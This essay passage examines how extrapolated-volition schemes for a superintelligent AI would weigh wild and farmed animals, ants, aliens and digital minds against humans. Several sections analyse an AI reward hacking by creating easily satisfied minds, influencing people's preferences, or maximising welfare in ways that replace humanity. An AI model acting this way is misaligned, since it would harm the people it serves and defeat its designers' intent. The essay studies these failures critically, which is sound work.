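Farmed animals would probably do well. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* suggests that advanced AI could offer meat grown from cells, animal bodies without brains, or conscious animals engineered to enjoy life in a factory farm. When people would give up almost nothing by ending cruelty, even weak concern is enough to end it. Arbital adds that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet human needs, so a small minority with strong objections should be able to prevent the harm.

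The prospects for wild animals are less clear. Michael Dickens recalls in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that ten years earlier he was reasonably confident CEV would treat wild animal suffering as a big problem. But even after full reflection, some people might sincerely want to keep parts of the Earth in their natural state, or to live in a real countryside with live, unmodified animals. They don't wish the animals any harm, but unmodified animals starve, catch diseases and eat each other.

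An AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might treat wildlife as a matter of personal choice, like pizza toppings. If 5 per cent of people wanted wild nature and a thousand Earth-like planets were divided equally among everyone, fifty planets could be full of wild animals. The future would then contain far more wild-animal suffering than the present, even though CEV had worked exactly as intended.

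Bargaining might reduce the problem. Most lovers of wilderness want other things too, and might accept a smaller reserve, or animals altered to feel less pain, in exchange for something they value more, though some would insist on unmodified animals. Happy animals might also far outnumber suffering ones if humanity did well. This would reassure a total utilitarian, but not someone who thinks happiness in one animal can't make up for agony in another.

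Tomasik also worries about people who would spread life through space regardless of suffering. One commenter on his essay bet that many more people care about animals' feelings than about the beauty of brutal nature, and care more strongly. Another response was that hundreds of organisations work to preserve the environment, while almost none work to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Both could be right, because people who give money to protect a forest may never have thought about how most of its animals die.

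### Majorities, minorities and vetoes

What happens to wild animals can depend on how the AI combines people's wishes. In an invented example, 10 out of every 100 people want the AI to end suffering in the wild, with a strength of 10. Another 5 want it to leave nature alone, with a strength of 8. The other 85 also prefer nature as it is, but only with a strength of 0.5.

| How the system combines wishes | What happens to wild animals |
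|---|---|
| One vote each | The AI leaves nature alone, by 90 votes to 10 |
| Votes weighted by strength | The AI intervenes, by 100 to 82.5 |
| Anyone with a strong objection can veto a change | Wild nature stays as it is, and nobody can create more of it |
| Everyone controls an equal share of nature | Suffering ends in 10 per cent of nature |
| Equal shares, followed by trade | Suffering might end in as much as 95 per cent |

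Trade helps because the 85 people care so weakly that the 10 could get their agreement by offering little in return. The weighted vote is so close that the AI would leave nature alone, by 103.75 to 100, if the 85 cared with a strength of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

A veto can protect animals, but it can also give power to people with terrible wishes. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg about one way of setting up the bargaining. Each person starts with a small chance of becoming dictator, and people then look for a deal that everyone prefers to that lottery. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while the others would create a world worth 1. To the others, the lottery is worth:

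0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would rather let the 1 per cent have every resource in exchange for a promise not to create hell, because that outcome is worth 0. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from such a lottery. But a designer who removes vetoes in response also removes one way for a few people to protect animals.

Majority rule is dangerous for any being without a vote. In 2004, Yudkowsky imagined that 80 per cent of people might be selfish even after extrapolation. They could then pass a rule allowing anyone with a computer to create innocent sentient minds and torture them, since this would harm none of the voters. He called this a real possibility but refused to ban it in advance, saying that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

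His later answer is a check based on the extrapolated volition of the people who build the system. The AI predicts what everyone's combined volition would do, then checks whether the builders' volition would approve. If it wouldn't, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. If the builders' volition would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This helps animals only if the builders would care about them on reflection, or if the "others" whose welfare matters include animals.

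### The order and length of extrapolation

The order of the steps can also change the result. CEV is supposed to establish which of Fred's desires he wants counted before it works out what his volition recommends. Suppose a hunter enjoys shooting deer and also wishes to be kinder. If the system asks her which desires to count before it tells her what a wounded deer feels, she may keep her love of hunting. If she learns about the deer first, she may ask the system to leave that desire out. Her choice may then affect her conclusions about fish, insects and wilderness.

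Yudkowsky recognises that different starting definitions could lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. His attitude is reasonable if the results differ in art or customs, but harder to accept if only one of them allows billions of animals to starve. He would let the system test two orders of evaluation and adjust how far it extrapolates, but only until it found enough agreement. Tomasik expects the choice of method to matter much more, because human values consist of many scattered intuitions, and a method that happens to emphasise some could produce a very different world.

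How far the system extrapolates could matter most for wild animals. Yudkowsky suggests that the system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future, and that it should be especially wary of positive instructions people can't yet understand. Closing factory farms would prevent a harm that many people already dislike. Redesigning predators so that they no longer kill is a detailed plan that most people would find bizarre, so it would need much broader agreement. These rules would tend to help farmed animals before wild ones. However, Yudkowsky says in the same paper that he no longer wants to build the rules into the starting system, because they might make it too hard to improve.

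The models of people may also be unreliable about which beings are sentient, the question that matters most for animals. Yudkowsky would require that the models not be sentient, to avoid creating new people inside the computer. He worries that this requirement could bias the results, or even prevent the system from predicting which simulations people would decide are sentient. A system that couldn't predict this might also struggle to predict whether people would consider ants sentient.

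### What present attitudes can tell us

Most people today value humans far more than animals. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* argues that our societies are deeply speciesist, meaning they give less weight to the interests of other species, and that an AI that simply copied people's dominant preferences could make this worse. Animal Ethics is an advocacy group, but experiments support its claim about people's attitudes.

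In *Humans First* (2022), the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between helping humans and helping animals. Most participants favoured the humans even when the researchers described the animals as having equal or greater mental capacities. They also gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, so beliefs about animals' minds explain part of the preference. The rest seems to depend on species alone. This counts against the hope that people would treat animals as equals once they knew more about them.

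Other evidence suggests that people learn much of this preference. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021), children aged five to nine and adults chose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Most of the children would save ten pigs over one human, while almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred pigs. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) offers a general account of how culture shapes what people value. If adults raised differently would have different attitudes to animals, an extrapolation could change those attitudes too. But the children's choices don't show what idealised adults would choose, and the adults may have learned something true as they grew up.

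These experiments also make people choose between humans and animals. A rich civilisation with advanced AI would face that choice less often, so people who would always save the human might still want every pig to live well. But people's kindness to dogs and pigs is weak evidence of what they would want for a trillion mosquito larvae.

People's behaviour is also hard to interpret. The commenter who disagreed with Tomasik pointed out that the same public buys factory-farmed meat and supports laws against cruelty to animals. The farms are out of sight and the meat is convenient, so people may care more than their shopping suggests. The commenter also cited the share of vegetarians in a 2012 reader survey by LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, as evidence that thinking harder increases concern for animals. The reply was that the figure, about 12 per cent, was probably typical of elite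 universities. People who join such a forum also differ from the public in many ways, so the survey can't show that reflection changed their minds.

Moral attitudes have changed enormously in the past. Yudkowsky wonders whether later generations will think of keeping chimpanzees in cages as we now think of slavery. Concern has often spread to groups that people once excluded, which gives some reason to expect it to spread further. But we judge past changes by the values they left us with, so they tend to look like progress whatever caused them. Arbital therefore focuses on changes that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. Few studies of attitudes to animals can separate these causes from fashion, convenience and social pressure.

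A campaign to change people's attitudes before the extrapolation began might also affect the result. An AI could try to undo the effects of such campaigns, but Tomasik asks where it would stop. There are more Catholics today partly because their church discouraged birth control, and he doubts anyone would correct for that. If the AI didn't undo past influences, the future of animals could depend partly on what people believed when someone switched it on.

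## Extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings

The philosopher Adrià Moret thinks that a human-only CEV puts animals at too much risk. In a 2023 paper, he proposes Sentientist CEV, under which an AI would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think in better conditions. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including wild animals, farmed animals and possibly digital minds.

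Moret claims there are very strong reasons for this proposal, but he accepts that other reasons might outweigh them. He does not conclude that anyone should build such a system, all things considered. In his proposal, every being has the same moral status, but a being's moral weight is the strength of its interests multiplied by the probability that it is sentient. The strength of its interests depends on its capacity for welfare.

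### The comparison with men and chief executives

Moret imagines two narrower versions of CEV. One extrapolates only the wishes of men, and the other only those of the chief executive of the lab that first builds a superintelligence. Either might turn out well. For example, men who reflected long enough might want women's interests to count as much as their own. But if designers could include everyone, few people would want them to take the risk of leaving anyone out. Women would depend entirely on how much idealised men cared about them, and under a human-only CEV animals depend on humans in the same way.

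Moret thinks the animals' position is worse. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and hens and digital minds are more distant from any human than other humans are. He asks what we would think of a men-only CEV in a world where men kept women in something like factory farms, for a benefit as small as the taste of meat. We would trust it even less than we do now. In his view, factory farming is the same kind of evidence about humans. It is real evidence, but it is better evidence of people's present habits than of what they would want after the reflection CEV is meant to supply.

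Most people would probably vote against giving animals an equal say. Moret answers that everyone a decision affects has a democratic claim to be heard. He adds that if people long ago had chosen whose wishes to extrapolate by what seemed fair to those in power, they would have left out many humans too.

In an online exchange about the paper, Dearnaley called the argument circular, because animals' pain gives us a reason to include them only if animals already matter. Moret replied that he was writing for readers who accept that animals matter. Some of those readers expect a human-only CEV to look after animals anyway. The comparison works well against them because it shows how much they are relying on a guess about idealised humans. It doesn't work against someone who thinks that women matter for their own sake and hens do not.

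### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Moret's most urgent reason concerns s-risks, which are risks of vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. People might deliberately take wildlife to other planets, or a poorly cleaned spacecraft might carry microbes to a planet where animals later evolved. Digital minds might suffer in simulations of history or evolution, or in simulations run for entertainment. The AI's own program might contain small parts that suffer, if something like pain turned out to be useful for controlling them.

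Moret gives several reasons why humans are less likely to be the victims. Copying a digital mind probably takes far fewer resources than raising a person. Wild animals keep breeding however much they suffer, while people in misery try to control what is hurting them, improve their lives or stop having children. People can also say they are in pain, whereas someone could run a suffering program without realising that it suffers.

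He does not estimate how likely any of this is. He argues that even a small chance matters when the outcome is so bad, and that Sentientist CEV would make it almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow such an outcome. If people filled a planet with suffering animals, those animals would join the extrapolation base as soon as they existed, and their wish for relief would be extremely strong. This safeguard works only if the AI recognises all suffering minds and can still reach them. Animals that evolved from stray microbes might suffer for a very long time before any AI found them.

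### What an idealised squirrel would want

In both versions of CEV, the AI would improve only its models of minds, without altering anyone's brain. A real squirrel would stay as it was unless the combined wishes favoured changing it. Moret uses this distinction to answer the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by the AI.

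According to Moret, an AI could extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, because all sentient beings want at least to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. A squirrel's mind should also be easier to model than a human's. He admits that we have no idea what an idealised squirrel would want, and that its wishes might be weird. But humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so he sees no reason to leave squirrels out.

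Small improvements to the model raise few problems. A squirrel that knew where a hawk was nesting would want to stay away, much as Fred would want box B. It is much less clear what the model would want after gaining language and centuries to reflect. Extrapolation for humans is guided partly by the kind of person each of us would like to be. A squirrel presumably has no such ideal, so the designers would have to decide what kind of thinker it should become, and its final wishes might depend more on their choices than on anything in the squirrel.

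The number of minds is another difficulty. A commenter on Tomasik's essay about CEV doubted that any physically plausible AI could compute even humanity's CEV, and ants vastly outnumber humans. An AI could reduce the computation by modelling one typical ant and counting its wishes once for every ant, but then any mistake about that ant would affect everyone.

### The rule for future beings

Moret wants future beings to count, but which beings will exist depends on what the AI does. He proposes that at each moment the AI should do whatever best fulfils the extrapolated wishes of the beings who exist at that moment. If its action brings new beings into existence, the AI includes their extrapolated wishes before it acts again.

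Moret contrasts this with a simpler rule, under which the AI serves whoever would exist after its action. Such an AI could create vast numbers of minds with very simple wishes and then satisfy those wishes. He calls this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way the designer never wanted.

For example, suppose only 100 people exist, and the AI scores how far it fulfils each being's wishes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and adds up the scores. It can either help the people or spend most of its resources on a million digital minds whose only wish is for a certain light to stay on.

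| Action | Fulfilment of each person | Fulfilment of each new mind | Total for those who exist afterwards | Total for those who exist now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the people | 0.9 | No new minds | 90 | 90 |
| Create a million simple minds | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000,010 | 10 |

Under the simpler rule, the AI creates the million minds and neglects the people. It would make the same choice if the rule used the average instead of the total, because creating the minds would raise the average from 0.9 to more than 0.999. Under Moret's rule, only the 100 people count when the AI makes this choice, so it helps them.

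### Whether the loophole is closed

Moret's rule removes the AI's direct incentive to create easily satisfied minds, but new minds could still come to outweigh existing ones later. Suppose 10,000 digital workers would raise the fulfilment of each of the same 100 people from 0.9 to 0.95. If the AI looks only at this immediate effect, it creates the workers, because the people's total fulfilment rises from 90 to 95. The base then contains 10,100 beings. Now suppose the workers want the people's land for more computers, and getting it would raise each worker's fulfilment by 0.1. The AI would give them the land, because the workers would gain 1,000 in total, while the people would lose only 95 even if their fulfilment fell to zero.

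Moret answers that the people's extrapolated wishes would take this into account. Idealised versions of them would know how the rule works, and would either refuse to create the workers or ask for workers with compatible wishes. This is a good answer if they can predict what the new minds would want once those minds' wishes were also extrapolated. A superintelligence might be able to predict this, but doing so is at least as hard as making the prediction about the squirrel. The people also can't make a binding agreement with the workers in advance, because once the new base exists, the AI will serve it.

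Foresight can also help one group gain power over another. If 60 of the 100 people want forests and 40 want cities, the 60 have a reason to create 100 new minds that love forests, which would give them a majority of 160 to 40. A commenter on Tomasik's essay described a "clone utility monster", a person who copies himself faster than everyone else until his values dominate. Another replied that the original population could foresee this and have the AI forbid cloning or give clones less weight. That would work if enough people opposed the cloning, but in the forest example the majority would gain from it. It also would not stop a company from making a billion copies of a friendly digital mind before anyone switched the AI on.

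How engineers build the rule also matters. If they train a system to maximise fulfilment over many years, measured at each moment by the wishes of whoever exists then, it would again score higher by creating simple minds, and also by making existing people easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models settings in which people's preferences change and an AI can influence them, and shows that existing alignment methods may systematically encourage questionable influence there. To avoid these incentives, an AI following Moret's rule would have to judge the whole future by present wishes, even though it knows it will later judge by different ones.

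Another way to close the loophole is to change what counts as a gain. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference. The million simple minds would then add nothing to the score. But a new being with even one frustrated wish would make things worse, so the AI would have a reason to prevent nearly every birth. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses related views on which it is good to satisfy the wishes people already have, but neutral to create new wishes and satisfy them. On these views, reprogramming someone to want easier things could leave that person worse off.

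Moret's rule blocks the crudest version of the hack by giving control to the beings who exist when the AI starts. Most of those beings are not human. If tiny animals have most of the weight in the base, their idealised wishes determine which minds the AI creates next.

### The exchange about ants

How much weight ants get depends on a rule that Moret left out of the published paper and posted in the online discussion. Under this rule, the AI should estimate the probability that a being has morally relevant interests because it is sentient, then multiply this by how strong those interests would be. He adds that the estimate should allow for how often people have wrongly denied that beings unlike themselves have such interests.

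Dearnaley imagined that biologists had established beyond reasonable doubt that dust mites feel pain. The AI would then stop discounting the mites' welfare for uncertainty, and he thought equal consideration would oblige it to phase out humans in favour of tinier animals.

The population figures from earlier sections show how much could depend on such a discovery. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that ants are sentient, and that if they are, an ant's interests are a millionth as strong as a human's. The world's 20 quadrillion ants then count for as much as 6 billion humans, slightly less than the 8 billion humans alive. If research raises the probability to 100 per cent, the same ants count for as much as 20 billion humans, or 2.5 times the human population.

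Dearnaley's objection is incomplete, because certainty about sentience would remove only one of the two factors in Moret's formula. If an ant's interests were a billionth as strong as a human's, all the ants together would count for no more than 20 million people. Dearnaley's argument for replacing humans also assumes that the AI maximises total welfare. Under Moret's rule, ants that don't exist have no say, so the AI would add more only if existing beings wanted more. By Dearnaley's figures, the AI could probably look after all existing ants and humans. But healthy ants breed, and each new ant would join the base of beings whose wishes count.

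Moret agreed that ants or dust mites could dominate the AI's goal if the AI followed their present wishes. He thought this was much less clear if their wishes were extrapolated, because idealised ants might want something other than more ants. For example, they might want the AI to raise real ants to superhuman intelligence, as idealised humans might want for themselves.

This reply does not show that idealised ants would be good for humans. Uplifted ants might be worse for humans than ordinary ones. If each came to need as many resources as a human, 20 quadrillion of them would need 2.5 million times as much as all humans now alive.

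Moret's second reply is that Sentientist CEV is designed to find the most coherent way to satisfy everyone's wishes. The AI would cause human extinction only if, however much it improved itself, it were physically unable to find a more coherent outcome that respected more humans' wishes. He called this unlikely but "something to worry about".

Whether coherence protects humans depends on how the AI measures it. In Arbital's version, the AI acts on wishes that most extrapolated humans share. If it counted the wishes of all sentient beings instead, ants could form a majority even if no human agreed with them. A stricter test might let any group block what it strongly opposed, which would protect humans but could also let a few beings prevent the AI from helping wild animals. The wishes of all sentient beings might also not cohere at all. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human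 flourishing, does not assume that even human flourishing has a coherent endpoint that an AI could extrapolate.

### Predators

Predators are an obvious example of Yudkowsky's worry about what animals might want, because the idealised version of a lion that wants to hunt might want a universe full of prey.

Moret replies that the prey would be in the base too. He thinks that escaping intense suffering is probably the strongest wish a sentient being can have, and an astronomical amount of suffering would require an astronomical number of beings with that wish. In an invented example, one lion wants to hunt with a strength of 10, and each of the 50 antelopes it would otherwise kill wants to escape with a strength of 8. Added together, the antelopes' wishes outweigh the lion's by 400 to 10. Moret accepts that a tiny risk remains but says that no proposal can rule out every bad outcome.

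This is a strong reply to the fear that predators would make the universe more violent. It also answers Arbital's scenario of animals ruling as god-emperors, since the animals under their rule would have a say. It is less informative about what happens to predators. If their prey always outweigh them, the AI has to deal with the ecological difficulties that Dearnaley described. Moret sees nothing wrong in principle with intervening in nature, and expects animals' extrapolated wishes to favour a programme to abolish suffering if they don't favour uplift.

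### The mildly hostile aliens

A reader of Moret's paper suggested a harder case, in which humanity encounters a much older and larger alien civilisation. The aliens only mildly dislike the existence of other species, but they are so numerous that their combined dislike outweighs humanity's will to live. They would never attack, because each of them cares too little, they cooperate badly, and defence is easier than attack. But humanity's own AI would extrapolate their wishes too and kill humanity for them.

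If 8 billion humans each have a wish to live of strength 1 million, their wishes add up to 8 × 10^15. But 10^16 aliens would outweigh them if each had a wish of strength 1 for humans to be gone.

Another commenter thought this was a problem with CEV in general, because any system that combines a group's values risks letting a majority oppress a minority. Moret agreed that other points might be relevant too: the AI might always be able to find an outcome that satisfied both sides well enough, and nobody knows how likely such a conflict is. He also noted that failures of cooperation between powerful agents threaten every proposal of this kind, including human-only CEV.

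Sentientist CEV is more exposed to this risk than the human-only version. We know who belongs to a human-only base, and most humans don't want humanity to die out. Sentientist CEV includes any sentient being that the AI's actions could affect, and we don't know in advance how many there are or what they want. The rule for future beings doesn't help, because the aliens already exist. Extrapolation might remove their dislike, as it might remove Fred's hatred, but a mild preference for living without neighbours isn't obviously a mistake that more knowledge would correct.

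A designer could tell the AI to count only beings' wishes about their own lives. The AI would then give no weight to the aliens' dislike of humans or to a human's wish that hens not suffer. Each hen's protection would therefore depend on the hen itself being included in the base.

### An earlier utilitarian critique

A decade before Moret's paper, Tomasik argued in *CEV: a utilitarian critique* (2013) that the choice of minds to extrapolate is "totally arbitrary", so the output will be too. He asked why the base should contain only living humans, and not animals, dead people, people who might have been born, or machines that want to maximise paperclips or suffering. Moret's proposal gives a reason for including animals, but it still leaves out the dead and those who will never exist. It would also include any sentient mind that wanted to maximise suffering.

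One commenter replied that the output would not be wholly arbitrary. Designers would still have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate and how, but the requirement to extrapolate and reconcile wishes rules out many possible goals, and the commenter thought the remaining goals were better than any alternative. This seems right, but two goals that meet the requirement can still treat animals very differently.

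Tomasik's second objection is that some people's values conflict even after long thought, as they do on abortion. He would welcome a reasonable extrapolation of his own values but doesn't want to mix them with those of people who hope to spread life regardless of suffering. He suggests that CEV could be worse than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, since that might lead to far less suffering. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on Tomasik caring much more about suffering than happiness, which is unusual. Including the victims of suffering in the extrapolation, as Moret proposes, would at least give their wishes weight against those of the people Tomasik worries about.

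He also thought CEV would almost certainly never happen. An army that built a powerful AI would give it goals that kept its own country dominant, and a company would use the values of whoever controlled the project. Tomasik concluded that people who worry about wild animals should spread that concern, so that it might be mainstream by the time such an AI arrives. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* similarly argues that the values AIs learn before people hand over control could be our last chance to influence the welfare of future animals.

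A commenter warned that leaving out people whose values one dislikes would give every group a reason to rush to build the first AI. Tomasik initially doubted the related argument that supporting CEV would encourage others to cooperate. In an update from 2013–14, he was more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems, reasoning that cooperating means giving up some of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing.

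### Moret's reasons for caution

Moret's own case against trying to build Sentientist CEV begins with the risk of accidents. Moret thinks that if an AI narrowly missed its intended goal, a morally better goal could sometimes lead to a worse result. For example, an AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them but overlook or underweight some unfamiliar kind of suffering. An AI that cared less about digital minds would have less reason to create them, so the same mistake would do less harm. An error might also reverse the goal, so that the AI maximised the opposite of what all sentient beings want.

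If powerful people strongly preferred a human-only CEV, pushing for the wider version might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than if nobody had tried. Moret still thinks it is worth working out how much better the wider version would be, because people who have to compromise need to know what they are giving up.

In *Moral value for sentient animals alas not yet*, Dearnaley advises telling a CEV system that giving animals moral weight might be generous once it is practical, perhaps starting with the cleverest species, but that human survival comes first. After their exchange, Moret said Dearnaley's comments had made him less inclined to favour implementing Sentientist CEV, although he stood by the reasons in his paper.

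## Whether happier successors make up for those they replace

If another population could get more welfare from the resources humans use, total utilitarianism ranks a world with that population above a world with humans. On most other moral views, it doesn't follow that anyone should create that population at humans' expense.

In 1974, Robert Nozick used "utility monsters" to object that utilitarianism seems to require that we all be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Suppose a loaf of bread is worth 5 units of welfare to a hungry person and 500 to the monster. Maximizing total welfare means giving the monster this loaf and the next one, because its appetite never fades. Among humans, utilitarians can usually recommend sharing, since a well-fed person gains little from more bread.

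Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But as Shulman and Bostrom report, he noted that a large number of lives can have the same effect, and millions of lives are easy to imagine. A large enough population can play the role of the utility monster even if each member is quite ordinary. Ants were the example in earlier sections, and digital minds could fill the role more efficiently.

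### How digital minds could outdo humans

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary, a being far better than humans at turning resources into welfare. The simplest is copying. Anyone with spare hardware can duplicate a finished mind exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human one does in centuries. Owners could also delete a mind and immediately run a newer version on the same machine. If they did this often, a great many minds would have short lives, and minds that die young when they could have lived long might have an especially strong claim to more time.

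A digital mind also needs no food or housing, and it doesn't age or catch diseases. In Shulman and Bostrom's earlier example, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of life in total. At that rate, the energy that now supports 8 billion people would support 960 billion digital minds.

The ratio is a supposition, since nobody knows how much energy a conscious program would need, or whether a program can be conscious at all. But it leaves a lot of room for error:

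| What we assume about each digital mind | Expected welfare from the energy for one human month (human = 1) |
|---|---|
| Each month is as good as a human's | 120 |
| Each month is ten times as good | 1,200 |
| Each month is a tenth as good | 12 |
| Each month is as good, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that the mind is sentient | 1.2 |

A month of digital life could be better than a month of human life because we did not evolve to be happy. How much we enjoy food depends on how hungry we are, and boredom dulls most other pleasures. Engineers could leave these limits out. They might also build minds capable of greater pleasure than any human brain allows, though Shulman and Bostrom consider this more speculative. They point out that an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal gains it nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made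 our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. If so, the Moral Weight Project's assumption that the two are symmetrical is wrong for humans, though engineers could build machines for which it holds.

Processors run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at low speeds, so speeding it up adds little welfare per unit of energy. But it does allow a single mind to use an enormous amount of hardware.

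If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could create digital minds that are very easy to satisfy. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some theories exclude such odd preferences, but designers could instead give the minds ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality. Digital minds could also surpass humans on theories that value knowledge or friendship for their own sake, because they could know more and keep up more friendships for longer. Changing the theory of welfare is therefore unlikely to keep humans ahead of digital minds. If computers can't be sentient, humans would stay ahead on a theory that counts only experiences, but some theories that count preferences don't require sentience.

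### The case for accepting replacement

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating bacon by arguing that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for it than the pig, since without that demand there would be hardly any pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument, on which killing an animal does no overall harm if another takes its place and has a life as pleasant as the first would have had. On this view, sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents are moved to another without loss.

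Singer thinks that anyone who accepts the total view must accept this argument in principle. If creating happy lives is good, we should apparently replace almost all humans with a much larger number of small happy animals, such as mice. The argument also applies to humans whose mental abilities are similar to those of pigs. Singer imagines cloned children, altered so that they never develop beyond infancy, who live happily until doctors painlessly kill them for their organs. Someone who rejects this practice but accepts the argument for pigs needs a reason other than species.

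Parfit's example of two women gives the total view some support. One is pregnant, and her child will have a significant disability unless she takes a harmless pill. The other is not yet pregnant, and will have a child with the same disability unless she waits three months to conceive. Most people think both women should take the precaution, and that it would be equally wrong for either not to. But the second woman's child could not complain, because if she had waited, she would have had a different child. We seem to care how well off future people will be, as well as whether we harm particular individuals.

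This makes it hard to dismiss the welfare of beings who don't exist yet. But it falls well short of justifying replacement, because neither woman kills anyone and each has one child whatever she does. A defender of replacement also has to show that a new life can make up for ending an existing one.

Another argument is based on fairness. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether putting humans ahead of digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This counts against preferring humans merely because we are biological. But equal status gives digital minds no more right to our resources than we have to theirs, so the case for replacing us still depends on adding up welfare.

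### The wrong of killing

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Matthew Adelstein's critique of Eigenism, points out that the Repugnant Conclusion only compares two worlds. Someone can think that a huge population would be better without thinking that anyone should destroy the existing one to make room for it. An optimiser cannot separate these judgements, because it acts to bring about whichever available world ranks highest. In its ranking, killing counts against a world only through its effects on welfare, such as fear, grief and the good years victims lose.

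Most people think killing is wrong for further reasons. Singer offers one that a utilitarian can accept if welfare means having one's preferences satisfied. Self-aware beings want to go on living, and killing them thwarts that wish. A being that is conscious but has no idea of its own future has no such wish, so the birth of another can make up for its death. This would make some simpler animals replaceable, but not humans.

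The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's wish to live, newly created preferences should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answers that creating a preference in order to satisfy it has no value in itself. We don't, for example, make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. But like Fehige's view, this answer implies that nearly every birth makes things worse, which Singer calls a serious objection.

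A utilitarian could instead keep adding up welfare but count a person's thwarted plans as an extra loss. Suppose someone has 40 good years left, each worth 1 unit, and the energy for those years could support 4,800 years of equally good digital life. Replacing the person would be a net loss only if the thwarted plans counted for more than 4,760 units, which is 119 times the welfare of the person's remaining years. An extra loss of ordinary size would protect people from being replaced by slightly happier successors, but not by super-beneficiaries.

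An absolute ban on killing would protect people now alive from violence, but it would not stop an optimiser from lowering the birth rate, as in Dearnaley's scenario with ants. Humans could also lose their livelihoods without any optimiser. Shulman and Bostrom describe how copying digital workers might push wages down to what it takes to keep one running, which may be too little for a human to live on.

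An equal basic income, which many non-utilitarians support, could leave humans without enough to live on. Suppose taxes can pay for the needs of 8 billion people, and digital minds then raise the number of recipients to 960 billion. Each recipient now gets 1/120 of what a human needs for a year. A digital mind could live on that all year, but a human would run out after about three days. Avoiding this would require larger payments for humans or limits on copying digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair, since we would presumably restrict human reproduction too if people could have a baby every few minutes.

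### Claims of those who already exist

On person-affecting views, there is no duty to create super-beneficiaries. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further and argues that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings with much greater moral status, power or potential for welfare, because those beings would have stronger claims than ours.

A person-affecting rule, which counts only the welfare of existing beings, stops protecting humans in this way once the first super-beneficiary exists. Its welfare then counts like anyone else's, and it may be able to use nearly all available resources. An optimiser following the rule could give that mind more and more hardware and let it live thousands of years for each of ours. If the optimiser added up welfare, it would do this whenever the mind gained more than humans lost. A designer who relied on a person-affecting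 rule would therefore also have to stop everyone else from building a super-beneficiary.

### Whether people are more than receptacles

Another objection is that the total view misunderstands why welfare matters. John Rawls wrote that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. According to this criticism, utilitarians value happiness and treat people as a means of producing it, when we should value happiness because we value the people who have it.

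*Value Receptacles* (Chappell 2015) replies with "token-pluralistic utilitarianism", which treats each person's welfare as a separate thing of value. A gain to one person can then outweigh a loss to another without cancelling it, much as the birth of a second child does not cancel the death of the first. Utilitarians therefore have a reason to mourn everyone who loses out, which answers the charge that they must see people as interchangeable. But the view doesn't change which outcome has the larger total, so an AI that accepted it and maximised total welfare would still replace humanity if that raised the total, even though it would have reason to regret the loss.

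G. A. Cohen's conservatism about value would change the ranking. Cohen thought that good things deserve to be kept and cherished as well as promoted, which explains why it would be wrong to press a button that replaced your children with slightly better ones. Chappell considers this the best objection to utilitarianism. Adelstein responds in *Against Conservatism About Value* by rejecting Cohen's doctrine and accepting replacement.

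Cohen's idea has an advantage over a ban on killing. Because humanity itself exists and has value, there is a reason to keep it going even if nobody would die violently in the transition. A designer could express this by multiplying human welfare by a bonus. With the 120-to-1 ratio, the bonus would have to be above 120, or above 1,200 if digital months were ten times as good as ours. Successors that are efficient enough would outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but then the smallest benefit to humans would justify any amount of suffering in everyone else.

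### Reserving a small share for humans

Dividing the resources might give both sides most of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving humans everything (A), giving super-beneficiaries everything (B), and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent (C). The table shows the total welfare under each policy for 10,000 units of resources, assuming that each unit yields 1 unit of welfare for humans and 120 for digital minds.

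| Policy | Units for humans | Total welfare | Percentage of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.83 |
| B | 0 | 1,200,000 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 1,199,881 | 99.99 |

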